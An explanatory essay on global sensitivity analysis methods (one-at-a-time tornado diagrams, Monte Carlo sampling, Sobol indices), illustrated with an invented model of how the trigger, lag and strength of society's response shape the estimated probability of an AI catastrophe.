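# Global sensitivity analysis of AI catastrophe models: which parameters drive the spread

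## How a catastrophe model includes society's response to danger

Global sensitivity analysis is a family of methods for measuring how much each uncertain input of a mathematical model contributes to the uncertainty of its output. Modellers can apply it to models that estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. No such event has happened, so they can't estimate its probability from past cases. Instead, they combine many uncertain judgments, from the pace of AI progress to the odds that governments would step in.

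Society's response is among the hardest parts of a catastrophe model to estimate. Companies recall products, legislatures pass laws, and states sign agreements in response to danger. A model that leaves out these reactions will overstate the risk if they would have worked. A model that includes them needs estimates of when they would start and how much they would help, and there is little evidence for either.

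### From separate judgments to one probability

The simplest catastrophe models are chains of conditions that must all hold. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a chain as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace a failure back to its causes. In their tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions. Superintelligence must be possible through a self-improving AI, people must build the first such AI, and attempts to contain it must fail. Attempts to give it safe goals must also fail, it must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on the tree because they judged many of the parameters too uncertain to quantify without much more research.

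*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) assigns probabilities to six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. It gives a 65% chance that by 2070 people will be able to build, at an affordable cost, highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power, an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build them, and a 40% chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. It then gives a 65% chance that deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, a 40% chance that this will lead to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity, and a 95% chance that such an outcome would count as an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%.

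Society's response is already included in the fourth and fifth numbers of this calculation. Carlsmith doesn't put the fourth premise higher partly because he expects "warning shots", early and containable failures that alert people to the problem, and some adequate reaction to them. The fifth is only 40% partly because the world might still respond effectively after a trillion dollars of damage. Cutting that 40% to 20% halves the total. But we can't tell from the product whether the cut represents a faster response or a more forceful one, because none of its terms has a date. The same is true of a shorter formula by Wisakanto and colleagues, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). It multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that harm follows.

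To represent timing, modellers use a hazard. The hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Monthly hazards add up over time to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe over the whole period is

P = 1 − exp(−H).

The term exp(−H) is the probability of getting through the period without a catastrophe. Gan (2026) gives an example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*: a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe is about 11%. Over sixty months, the same hazard gives H = 0.6. The probability is then 45% rather than 60%, because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if none has happened earlier. The danger window, W, is the number of months during which a catastrophe is possible.

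The hazard can change over time. In one version of the economic model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), it is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth driven by AI raises it by a steady amount each year. In another version, it rises towards a ceiling. Gan's paper on slowing AI development separates the hazard of having a dangerous system in use, which accumulates with time, from the hazard of building a stronger one, which accumulates with progress. A pause in development stops only the second. This matters for any model of society's response, because some hazard would remain even if everyone obeyed the pause.

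### The response function and its four parameters

A response function is the rule by which a model turns signs of danger into regulation or caution that lowers the hazard. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) includes an explicit one, although the danger it models is an economic crisis. Rapid adoption of AI shrinks the share of national income that goes to workers, and government transfers, which depend on conditions some time earlier, make up for the loss. The depth of the crisis is proportional to max(0, loss − transfers), so once transfers cover the loss, further transfers make no difference.

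In the paper's simulations of rapid adoption, a delay of more than two years with small transfers leads to a fall of over 40% in labour's share. A delay of half a year with transfers about three times as large keeps that share above 40%. The paper concludes that policy, not technology, determines the outcome, but this comparison does not support that conclusion. Both runs have the same speed of adoption, so they cannot show that speed matters less. They also differ in both delay and transfer size, so they do not show which of the two caused the difference.

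Four parameters describe most response functions. The trigger, t, is the point at which something sets off the response. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the example of a halt to AI development that begins when evidence emerges that a system poses an acute risk of catastrophic harm. How much evidence to require is a choice. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) suggests that regulators may need to act on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, because delay can cost orders of magnitude more than early action when harm spreads exponentially. This reasoning supports an early trigger only where harm does spread that way.

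Strength, s, is the fraction of the hazard, from 0 to 1, that the response removes once it is in effect. One possible response is a law that forbids companies to deploy a powerful system until they have made a documented argument that it is safe, known as a safety case. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% in its worked example of full-speed development and at 40% under a safety-case regime. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the 40% as the target for one of its pause scenarios and states that this is a modelling assumption. Going from 75% to 40% lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.51, so a response in force from the start would need a strength of about 0.63. Both probabilities are judgments, and errors in them would affect the 0.63.

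A warning shot can also trigger a response of almost no strength. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between developers in which almost all of the prize goes to the winner. A warning shot may convince them that the danger is greater than they thought, yet they keep racing unless the event is bad enough to bring in outside measures, such as liability rules, that change what they stand to gain or lose. Under some beliefs about themselves and their rivals, they even speed up. The response would then have negative strength, which a range from 0 to 1 rules out by assumption.

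The lag, l, is the number of months between the trigger and the response taking effect. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, which is about robots and other AI systems with bodies, Liu (2026) distinguishes three delays: the time until effects become visible, the time institutions take to act on a verified signal, and the time support takes to reach the people affected. The first delay comes before the trigger and the second after it, so a model that uses a single "delay" for both merges two parameters. Liu usefully counts the institutional delay as over only once there is a new enforceable obligation or a formal review, not just a public statement.

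Actual response lags vary widely. Carlsmith notes that a company can quickly decide to recall a product. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* assumes weeks to months for changes in interest rates, one to three years for new transfer programmes, and three to ten years for retraining and similar reforms. Liu reports that the European Union's AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but that its main rules for high-risk systems apply 16 or 24 months later, depending on the type of system.

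A slow response and a weak one can be hard to tell apart. Carlsmith uses climate change as a comparison. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay high-level attention in the late 1960s, a scientific consensus formed from the 1980s, and the problem was still growing when he wrote. One modeller could represent that history as a lag of many decades, and another as a prompt response with a strength near zero. Both fit the record so far but imply very different futures.

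The last parameter is the form of the response, meaning its shape over time. A ban on training certain systems that takes effect on a single day is a step. A licensing scheme whose inspectors reach one developer after another is a ramp. The AI Act falls between the two because its staged dates make a series of steps.

### A model small enough to solve by hand

The following model is invented. Its numbers illustrate the methods and are not estimates of AI risk.

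A danger window lasts W months, and within it the hazard is a constant h per month. A warning sets off a response in month t. The response takes effect l months later, as a sudden step, and removes a fraction s of the hazard until the window closes. So there are t + l months at the full hazard h, and then W − t − l months at the reduced hazard (1 − s)h. It is convenient to count what the response saves, in months of full hazard removed:

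R = s × max(0, W − t − l)

H = h × (W − R)

P = 1 − exp(−H)

The max(0, …) covers a response that arrives after the window has closed. It removes nothing, and it cannot add danger either.

Three inputs are uncertain. The trigger and the lag are each uniformly distributed from 0 to 30 months, and the strength is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. The three are independent in the model, which simplifies the arithmetic, but in reality they are probably related. Carlsmith thinks that sufficiently frightening failures might lead to extreme, globally coordinated measures, in which case dramatic triggers and strong responses would tend to occur together.

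The model has two versions with the same total danger. The long-window version spreads it over five years, and the short-window version concentrates it in half that time. Carlsmith worries about the short-window situation, writing that if little calendar time passes between the first warning shots and highly capable systems, there is little time to learn from the warning shots.

| | Long window | Short window |
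|---|---|---|
| Danger window, W | 60 months | 30 months |
| Hazard, h | 0.01 a month | 0.02 a month |
| H and P with no response | 0.6, 45% | 0.6, 45% |
| Months removed at central inputs (s = 0.5, t = l = 15) | 15 | 0 |
| H and P at central inputs | 0.45, 36% | 0.6, 45% |

The long-window and short-window versions are indistinguishable without a response, but differ by nine percentage points with the central response. The response takes effect in month 30 in both. In the long window, it halves the hazard for the remaining 30 months. The short window closes just then, so the response has no effect, whether its strength is 0.5 or 1.

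### Level and spread

Running the model once at central inputs gives only one number, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to see how much the output could vary. They draw a random value for each uncertain input from its assumed distribution, run the model, record the output, and repeat this thousands of times. Murray and colleagues recommend this method for AI risk. They ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each quantity, fit distributions to the answers, and sample from these to get a distribution of possible risks instead of a single estimate. Four draws for the example model might look like this.

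| Trigger t | Lag l | Strength s | P, long window | P, short window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 0.8 | 21% | 30% |
| 20 | 25 | 0.4 | 42% | 45% |
| 12 | 18 | 0.9 | 28% | 45% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.3 | 36% | 37% |

The usual measure of how widely such results scatter is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the output. The variance of R, the months removed in the long window, equals the mean of its squares minus the square of its mean. The time left after the response takes effect, 60 − t − l, is never negative and has a mean of 30 months. A uniform input with a range of 30 has a variance of 30²/12 = 75, so t and l together contribute 150, and the mean square of the time left is 30² + 150 = 1,050. The strength has a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3. Multiplying the strength by the time left gives R a mean of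 15, a mean square of 1,050/3 = 350, and a variance of 350 − 15² = 125. The standard deviation is about 11 months.

In the short window, the max(0, …) term makes the calculation longer, but the method is similar and gives a mean of 2.5 months and a variance of 18.75. The response comes too late in exactly half of all cases. The mean P is about 36% in the long window, with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points, and about 42% in the short window, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The 42% mean is lower than the 45% from the run at central inputs because that run leaves out the cases where the response comes early enough to help.

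The mean measures the level of an estimate, and the standard deviation measures its spread. People who argue over AI risk mostly argue over the level. Carlsmith raised his own estimate from about 5% to over 10% in a note of May 2022, but that change alone doesn't show how sure he was of either figure. His estimate also had a large spread. When he assigned low-end and high-end values to his six premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Sampling from distributions narrowed that range somewhat, because independent random draws seldom put all six premises at their high end together. Carlsmith added that sampling misses some of the correlations between premises, and correlated premises would make such extremes more common.

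Uncertainty analysis measures the width of the spread. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% and the 7.5 points for the long window are both results of this kind, and neither is broken down by input. Sensitivity analysis attributes a share of the spread to each input, so an analyst can tell, for instance, whether better knowledge of the lag would narrow the estimate more than better knowledge of the strength.

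An input can strongly affect the estimated probability without contributing to its spread. The example model treats the hazard h as a known constant, so h contributes nothing to the variance of 125, and a sensitivity analysis will rank only t, l and s. Yet doubling h to 0.02 in the long window would raise the probability without a response from 45% to 70%, a larger change than the central response makes.

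## One-at-a-time analysis and the tornado diagram

The simplest way to rank the trigger, the lag and the strength is one-at-a-time analysis, which varies each input across its range while holding the others at a fixed baseline and measures how far the output moves. Asking what would happen if a law took effect a year earlier is an informal version of this.

### Building a tornado

Analysts first run the model at a baseline, usually the central or most likely value of every input. They then run it with the first input at the bottom of its range and again with that input at the top, and return the input to its baseline value before starting on the next. With k uncertain inputs this takes 2k + 1 runs, or seven for the example model.

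For the long window, the baseline is the earlier run at central inputs (s = 0.5, t = l = 15), with R = 15 and P = 36%. At a strength of 0, the response cancels nothing and P is 45%. At a strength of 1, it cancels all 30 months that remain after it takes effect, and P falls to 26%. At half strength, a trigger in month 0 leaves 45 months after the response takes effect, and the response cancels 22.5 of them. A trigger in month 30 leaves 15 months, and the response cancels 7.5. Changing the lag has the same effect as changing the trigger because the model uses only their sum.

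| Input | Low end | High end | R at low end | R at high end | P at low end | P at high end | Width in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 45% | 26% | 30 months |
| Trigger | 0 | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 31% | 41% | 15 months |
| Lag | 0 | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 31% | 41% | 15 months |

To make a tornado diagram, analysts draw each row as a horizontal bar between its two results, mark the baseline with a vertical line, and put the widest bar on top, so the stack narrows downwards like a funnel cloud. Here the strength has the widest bar, at about 19 percentage points, and the trigger and the lag tie at about 10 points each. A reader would conclude that the strength matters about twice as much as either timing input.

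The full width of the diagram understates the uncertainty of the estimate. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, found papers that take the lowest and highest results of the one-at-a-time runs as the range of the output. For the example model, that range would be 26% to 45%. But the true range goes down to 0%, because a full-strength response that takes effect in month 0 cancels the entire hazard. About 11% of random draws from the input distributions give a probability below 26%, including the first of the four draws shown earlier, with P at 21%. In all of these cases the response is both strong and early, a combination that never occurs when a method moves one input at a time from the centre.

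### The ranking depends on the baseline

In the long window, moving the strength from 0 to 1 changes R by the time left at the baseline, 60 − t − l, and moving the trigger or the lag from 0 to 30 changes R by 30 × s. The width of each bar therefore depends on where the analyst has fixed the other inputs.

Suppose the analyst keeps the same model and ranges but expects a forceful but late response, and so chooses s = 1 and t = l = 25 as the baseline. Only 10 months are left when the response takes effect, so varying the strength moves R only between 0 and 10. Varying either the trigger or the lag moves R between 5 and 35. The strength now has a bar of 10 months and the other two have bars of 30 months each, which reverses the ranking. In probabilities, varying the strength moves P between 39% and 45%, and varying the trigger moves it between 22% and 42%.

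Both tornado diagrams are correct. At the central baseline, acting a month earlier removes only half a month of hazard because the response has half strength. At the late baseline, it removes a full month, and little time is left for extra strength to act on. If an analyst picked a baseline at random from the input distributions, response strength would have the widest bar five times out of six. The central baseline therefore gives the more typical result, but its diagram doesn't show that another baseline can give a different one.

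The diagram is more misleading for the short window. The central response comes too late to remove anything, so the strength has no bar at all. The trigger and the lag have one-sided bars. An earlier trigger can raise R to 7.5 months and lower P from 45% to 36%, while a later one changes nothing. An analyst who trusted this diagram might fix the strength at 0.5. That would cut the variance of R from 18.75 to 12.5, because the response arrives in time in half of all cases and its strength matters in every one of them. The Sobol indices in the next sections attribute part of this spread to the strength.

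DICE, a much larger model built by the economist William Nordhaus, links economic growth, carbon emissions and the damage from warming. Nordhaus increased eight of its inputs, one at a time, by one to six standard deviations. Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2012) reexamined his results in *Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Modelling* and found that the ranking of the inputs changed with the size of the step. For example, the social cost of carbon, the damage done by each additional unit of emissions, was $28.10 at the baseline. Increasing climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles) by one standard deviation raised it to $38.07, and the same step in productivity growth raised it to $36.07. At two standard deviations, productivity growth had the larger effect, raising the cost to $48.08 against $46.44 for climate sensitivity. At three, climate sensitivity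 again had the larger effect.

The results for global emissions in 2105 were stranger. Raising productivity growth by four standard deviations increased emissions by 445%, but raising it by six increased them by only 29%. It was by far the most influential input at four standard deviations but ranked third at six, behind the rate at which the economy sheds carbon and the size of the future population. Nordhaus had tested only increases because he considered the results close enough to linear for these to show the pattern, which was a fair description of most of his inputs but not of productivity growth. Values six standard deviations from the mean are so improbable that few people would plan for them, so the smaller effect there matters less than the changes in ranking at one, two and three standard deviations.

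One-at-a-time results can also decide which inputs an analyst examines at all, and later analysis of the remaining inputs cannot reveal the influence of one that was dropped. Nordhaus selected the eight inputs with an earlier one-at-a-time exercise and gave probability distributions only to those. When Anderson and colleagues varied every input in DICE by 10% in either direction, the dominant input for the welfare of all generations was not among the eight. That input sets how quickly an additional dollar loses value as people become richer. The comparison isn't quite fair to Nordhaus, since welfare was not one of the two outputs in his tables and the 10% range was arbitrary, although ranges of 5% and 20% gave consistent results.

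### The corners of the input space

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, proposed a geometric proof of how little of the range of possibilities the method visits, to persuade modellers who had ignored the statistical literature. If every input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible combinations of three inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, with the baseline at its centre. Moving one input to an end of its range leads to the middle of a face. The six points reached this way all lie on the largest sphere that fits inside the cube.

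That sphere fills π/6 of the cube, or about 52%. The other 48% is near the edges and corners, where two or three inputs are far from their central values at once. The sphere's share shrinks as inputs are added, and in ten dimensions it is only about 0.25%. The points from a one-at-a-time analysis are never more than 0.5 from the centre, however many inputs there are, but the corners get farther away. They are 0.87 from the centre in three dimensions and 1.58 in ten, where there are 1,024 corners.

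Saltelli and colleagues note that even 0.25% overstates the coverage, because the points lie only along the axes and don't fill the sphere.

Saltelli (2016) overstated the problem in writing that a ten-input analysis of this kind amounts to "a state of total blindness" about what the model does when its inputs can move freely. The volume of the sphere measures where the points are, not how much they reveal about the rest of the cube. If the effects of the inputs simply add up, an analyst can calculate the output at any corner by adding the separate changes to the baseline, even though 99.75% of the cube is unvisited. A random sample of a thousand points also leaves a ten-dimensional cube almost empty, with fewer points than the cube has corners. The unvisited volume matters only if the effects don't add up, but the argument does establish that one-at-a-time points cannot reveal whether they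 do, since no two inputs ever leave the baseline together.

The example model does. In its best case, with full strength and no delay, R is 60. Adding the separate gains from the tornado diagram to the central baseline of 15 gives only 45, with 15 from the strength and 7.5 each from the trigger and the lag. By this sum, a perfect response would still leave a 14% chance of catastrophe, whereas in the model it leaves none.

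### How common the method is

To find out how much published work depends on one-at-a-time analysis, Saltelli and colleagues searched the Scopus database for English-language journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in the title, abstract or keywords. They found about 6,000. They took the twenty most cited in each of 19 fields, from medicine to decision science, and read 324 papers. They discarded 44 that contained no relevant analysis or varied only one input, which left 280.

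Of these, 34% used one-at-a-time methods, 41% used global methods, and 25% had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear. The review's headline figures are less consistent. The abstract reports that 42% of papers fail to explore the input space properly. The conclusion reports inadequate methods in up to 65%, or a little over 20% if every model of unclear type is counted as linear. The 34% is the simplest count and the safest to use.

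The review also recorded whether each model was linear, because one-at-a-time analysis is adequate for linear models. Only 7% clearly were, and 61% clearly were not. But one-at-a-time analysis can also be adequate for a nonlinear model if the effects of its inputs are additive. Runs at several points along each input's range would describe such a model completely. Some of the analyses that the review counts as deficient may therefore have ranked their inputs correctly, though finding out how many would require re-examining each model.

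The sample is also skewed towards older papers, because highly cited papers are older on average. The eight reviewers, who divided the reading among themselves, favour global methods. They argue that ordinary papers are unlikely to be better than the most cited ones, and a cruder text search of a larger set of papers supports them. It found global methods in an even smaller share, though it would have missed simple global methods that a paper did not mention by name.

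Medical papers often use a Monte Carlo simulation to show the overall uncertainty and a tornado diagram to show which inputs matter. The simulation already contains the data to show which inputs matter better than the diagram does. Plotting the output of every random run against each input would show which inputs the output follows most closely while all the others vary, and would need no new runs. AI risk estimates that sample from expert distributions, as Murray and colleagues recommend, could use their samples the same way.

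In their review, Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why modellers keep using one-at-a-time analysis. Its results are easy to explain, because when only one input moves, any change in the output must come from that input. Moving many inputs at once also makes a complicated model more likely to crash, although Saltelli and colleagues consider this an advantage of global methods because the crashes expose errors. In the 2017 preprint of the review, they add that modellers often trust their baseline and don't want to stray far from it. Finally, letting every input vary may produce an embarrassingly wide range of results. For example, a cost-benefit analysis might show that a project could bring either large gains or large losses when its sponsor had hoped for a clear verdict.

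### When a tornado is the right tool

Some of these reasons are good, starting with computing time. A tornado diagram for a model with 45 inputs needs 91 runs. A standard global method needs about N × (k + 2) runs, where k is the number of inputs and N is often 1,000 or more, so the same model would need at least 47,000. If each run takes an hour, only the tornado is practical. The advantage shrinks for models that run in seconds, or where analysts can extract a global ranking from one ordinary Monte Carlo sample, as Anderson and colleagues did with 10,000 runs of DICE.

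A tornado diagram also shows the direction of each effect. In the example, a stronger response lowers P and a later trigger raises it. A share of the variance has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a later trigger raises or lowers P.

One-at-a-time results depend on the baseline, which is a defect in a general ranking but useful to a decision-maker when the baseline describes the actual situation. For example, if a legislature has passed a law that will take effect in 18 months and a minister wants to know what speeding it up by six months would achieve, the right comparison changes the lag and holds everything else at its actual value. Averaging over all the laws the country might have passed would answer a different question. For an AI catastrophe, though, hardly any of the inputs has a known actual value, and the central baseline is only the middle of several wide guesses.

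A tornado diagram ranks inputs correctly if its bars span comparable parts of the input distributions, such as the 5th to the 95th percentile of each, and the inputs' effects are additive. In the long window, moving the strength from 0 to 1 but the trigger only from month 10 to month 20 would give bars of 30 and 5 months, and much of that difference would come from the choice of ranges.

Analysts can check the second condition with a few additional runs, most quickly by moving two inputs together and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. From the central baseline in the long window, raising the strength to 1 adds 15 months to R, and moving the trigger to month 0 adds 7.5. If the effects were additive, the two changes together would add 22.5 months and bring R to 37.5, but the model gives 45. The extra 7.5 months come from an interaction, because the stronger response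 also acts on the months gained by the earlier trigger.

*A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) describes a more systematic check that runs the one-at-a-time analysis from two settings of the whole model, such as one with every input at its unfavourable end and one with every input at its favourable end. Moving each input alone from the first setting to the second measures its individual effect. Moving each input alone back from the second setting measures its total effect, which is the part of the overall change that would be lost if that input did not change. If the effects add up, the two measurements agree for every input, and any gap between them is due to interaction. The check takes 2(k + 1) runs for k inputs, one more than an ordinary tornado diagram.

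For the long window, the unfavourable setting is s = 0 and t = l = 30, with R = 0. The favourable setting is s = 1 and t = l = 0, with R = 60. The results are as follows.

| Input moved | Individual effect, from the unfavourable end | Total effect, from the favourable end |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0 months | 60 months |
| Trigger | 0 months | 30 months |
| Lag | 0 months | 30 months |

At the unfavourable end, changing one input alone doesn't help. A full-strength response arrives just as the window closes, and an earlier response of strength zero removes nothing. The whole 60-month gain between the two settings comes from changing inputs together. Less extreme settings would show some individual effects too, but no choice of settings within the ranges would eliminate the gaps.

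The same paper applies the check to a model of a nuclear reactor accident in which a large loss of coolant damages the core. The model has 45 inputs: the frequency of the initial leak and the probabilities of 44 failures. Like Barrett and Baum's fault tree for superintelligence, it multiplies the probabilities of events that must happen together. In 92 runs between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the inputs, the frequency of the leak ranked first by both individual and total effect. Below it, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Faults in the level control ranked second by individual effect and ninth by total effect, while one deep-well pump being out of service for maintenance ranked thirteenth by individual effect and second by total effect. The pump's higher rank by total effect makes engineering sense, because a reactor has backup systems and a missing pump does little harm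 until other equipment fails as well.

This check is reliable only if raising a given input always moves the output in the same direction. Otherwise, interactions of opposite sign can cancel out and leave no gap. The reactor model meets this condition, as does the example model, where more strength never raises the danger and more delay never lowers it. DICE does not, because its emissions rise and then fall with productivity growth, so two settings would not be enough. For models like this, analysts can use a Monte Carlo sample to estimate the share of the output's variance that each input explains on its own. If the inputs are independent and their effects are additive, these shares sum to 1. For the eight DICE inputs, Anderson and colleagues attributed about 42% of the variance in the social cost of carbon, and about 61% of that in emissions, to interactions between pairs of inputs.

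## Sobol indices: dividing the variance among the inputs

Anderson and colleagues attributed 42% of the variance in their DICE analysis to interactions between inputs. The standard way to separate interactions from the effect of each input alone is to use Sobol indices, named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol'. Each index is a share of the output's variance. For each input, analysts usually report a first-order index, which measures the input's effect alone, and a total index, which also includes its interactions with other inputs.

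### Splitting a model into effects

Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved that a function of several inputs can be split into a sum of simpler functions. The sum starts with a constant. It then has one function for each input, one for each pair of inputs, and so on up to a single function of all the inputs together. With three inputs, this gives

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₁₃(x₁, x₃) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃) + f₁₂₃(x₁, x₂, x₃).

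The constant term f₀ is the mean of the output. The effect of one input at a given value is the output averaged over all the other inputs, with that input held fixed, minus the mean. The interaction of two inputs is the output averaged over the rest, with both held fixed, minus the mean and both separate effects.

In the long window, the months removed are R = s × (60 − t − l), with a mean of 15. At a given strength s, the average over all triggers and lags is 30s, so the separate effect of the strength is 30s − 15, or 30(s − ½). At a given trigger t, the average over all strengths and lags is ½(45 − t), and subtracting 15 leaves −½(t − 15). The lag has the same effect as the trigger. The whole decomposition is

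R = 15 + 30(s − ½) − ½(t − 15) − ½(l − 15) − (s − ½)(t − 15) − (s − ½)(l − 15).

Multiplying out the brackets gives back s × (60 − t − l). For a full-strength response with a trigger in month 0 and a lag of 15 months, the terms are 15 for the mean, 15 for the strength, 7.5 for the trigger, 0 for the lag, and 7.5 for the interaction of strength and trigger, which add up to 45. The interaction term is the surplus that appeared when the two inputs moved together from the central baseline.

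Every term except the constant averages to zero over each of its inputs. If the inputs are independent, the product of any two different terms therefore also averages to zero. The variance of the output is the average of the squared sum of the non-constant terms. The cross products in that square average to zero, so the variance of the output is the sum of the variances of the terms.

| Term | Formula | Variance | Share |
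|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 30(s − ½) | 75 | 0.60 |
| Trigger | −½(t − 15) | 18.75 | 0.15 |
| Lag | −½(l − 15) | 18.75 | 0.15 |
| Strength and trigger | −(s − ½)(t − 15) | 6.25 | 0.05 |
| Strength and lag | −(s − ½)(l − 15) | 6.25 | 0.05 |
| Trigger and lag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 125 | 1.00 |

The variance of each term follows from the variances of the inputs. The strength has a variance of 1/12, so its term has a variance of 30² × 1/12 = 75. The trigger has a variance of 75, and its term has a quarter of that, 18.75. The interaction term has a variance of 1/12 × 75 = 6.25. The sum matches the 125 calculated earlier without decomposition.

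The trigger and the lag interact only in the short window, where a late trigger can leave no time for a shorter lag to help. In the long window, a month of delay has the same effect whichever of them causes it.

### What learning one input would achieve

The first-order index of an input x is the variance of its separate effect, divided by the variance of the output Y:

S = Var(E[Y | x]) / Var(Y)

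Here E[Y | x] is the average output at a given value of x. The index has a useful interpretation because the variance of any output splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | x]) + E[Var(Y | x)].

The last part is the average variance that remains after x is known exactly. So S is the share of the variance that learning x is expected to remove. *sensobol* (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2021), which describes a software package for calculating these indices, reserves the first-order index for ranking inputs by their contribution (factor prioritization).

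In the long window, learning the strength would cut the variance of R from 125 to 50 on average, and learning the trigger would cut it only to 106.25. An analyst who could settle only one question before a decision should therefore find out how much of the hazard a response would remove rather than when it would start.

Learning the strength s reduces the variance of R only on average. Once s is known, the variance is 150s², which is 0 if s is 0 and 150 if s is 1. The latter is more than at the start, because each month of delay matters twice as much as it did at half strength. Learning the strength increases the variance whenever s is above about 0.91, so finding out that a response is strong can make the estimate more favorable while widening its spread.

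The index also assumes that someone could learn the input exactly. This is doubtful for the strength, which depends on how well untried rules would restrain AI systems that don't exist yet. Researchers could narrow the range of the lag more easily by studying how long past laws took to come into force. The index measures the benefit of learning an input exactly but not how hard that would be, so an input with a modest first-order index may still be the better one to research.

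The first-order indices also explain why the central tornado diagram was a fair guide to this model. Its bars are 30, 15 and 15 months wide, and uniform distributions of those widths have variances of 75, 18.75 and 18.75, exactly the first-order terms. The match holds because R is linear in each input and the baseline sets every input at its mean. A bar twice as wide means four times the variance, so readers who compare bar widths will underestimate how far the strength leads the other inputs.

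### What fixing one input would cost

The first-order indices sum to 0.90 in the long window, and the missing 0.10 is interaction. With three inputs, an analyst can list every interaction separately. With ten, as Puy and colleagues point out, the decomposition has 1,023 terms besides the constant, of which 45 are pairs. Homma and Saltelli (1996), in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*, built on the work of Sobol' and introduced a single index that covers the total effect of an input, including all its interactions:

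ST = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs but x]) / Var(Y)

The fraction on the right is the share of the variance that someone would remove by learning everything except x. Whatever remains must involve x, either alone or in combination, so

ST = E[Var(Y | all inputs but x)] / Var(Y).

When the trigger and the lag are known but the strength is not, the average of R is half the time left, ½(60 − t − l). The variance of this average is 150/4 = 37.5, so the total index of the strength is 1 − 37.5/125 = 0.70. When the strength and the lag are known but the trigger is not, the average is s × (45 − l). Its variance is 100, so the total index of the trigger is 1 − 100/125 = 0.20. Adding the indices in the table above gives the same results, 0.60 + 0.05 + 0.05 for the strength and 0.15 + 0.05 for the trigger.

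| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Trigger | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Lag | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Sum | 0.90 | 1.10 |

The total indices sum to more than 1 because each interaction counts towards both of its inputs. An input's total index is never smaller than its first-order index, and the two are equal only if the input takes part in no interactions.

Analysts use the total index to decide which inputs they can stop treating as uncertain. If an input's total index is close to zero, they can fix that input at one value, a step known as factor fixing. Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, proved bounds on the resulting error, measured as the average squared difference between the full model and the model with the input fixed, divided by the variance of the output. The error is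 at least as large as the total index, whatever value the analyst chooses. If the analyst picks the value at random from the input's distribution, the error is less than three times the total index more than half the time.

In the long window, the best month at which to fix the trigger is month 15, where the error is exactly 0.20. Fixing it at month 0 or month 30 gives an error of 0.80. A randomly chosen month gives 0.40 on average, which is twice the total index, and the error is below three times the index for about four choices in five. Fixing the trigger at month 15 lowers the standard deviation of R from 11.2 to 10 months, which is tolerable for someone who only wants a rough idea of the spread. But individual results would be wrong by up to 15 months, so a total index of 0.20 is too large for the input to count as unimportant.

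Small total indices also give some protection when an analyst fixes several inputs at once. Sobol' defined the indices for groups as well as for single inputs, and the total index of a group never exceeds the sum of its members' total indices, a bound that first-order indices don't provide. If twenty inputs each have a total index of 0.001, the total index of the group is at most 0.02.

### Why a first-order index of zero is not enough

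An input can have a first-order index of zero and still affect the output. Suppose the strength in the example is uniformly distributed from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, so that the response is as likely to add danger as to remove it. The average of R is then 0 for every trigger month, because the helpful and harmful cases cancel out, so the trigger's first-order index is exactly 0. Its total index is still 25/350, or about 0.07, because an early trigger gives either kind of response more time to act. An analyst who fixed the trigger because its first-order index was 0 would lose this part of the spread without noticing.

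The gap between first-order and total indices can be far larger. Puy and colleagues analysed a model of a population that grows towards the limit its environment can support, with uncertain growth rate, limit and initial population size. The growth rate had a first-order index of 0.028 and a total index of 0.760. For the initial size, these were 0.115 and 0.861. The interaction between these two inputs accounted for about 67% of the variance, while the three inputs' individual effects together accounted for about 26%.

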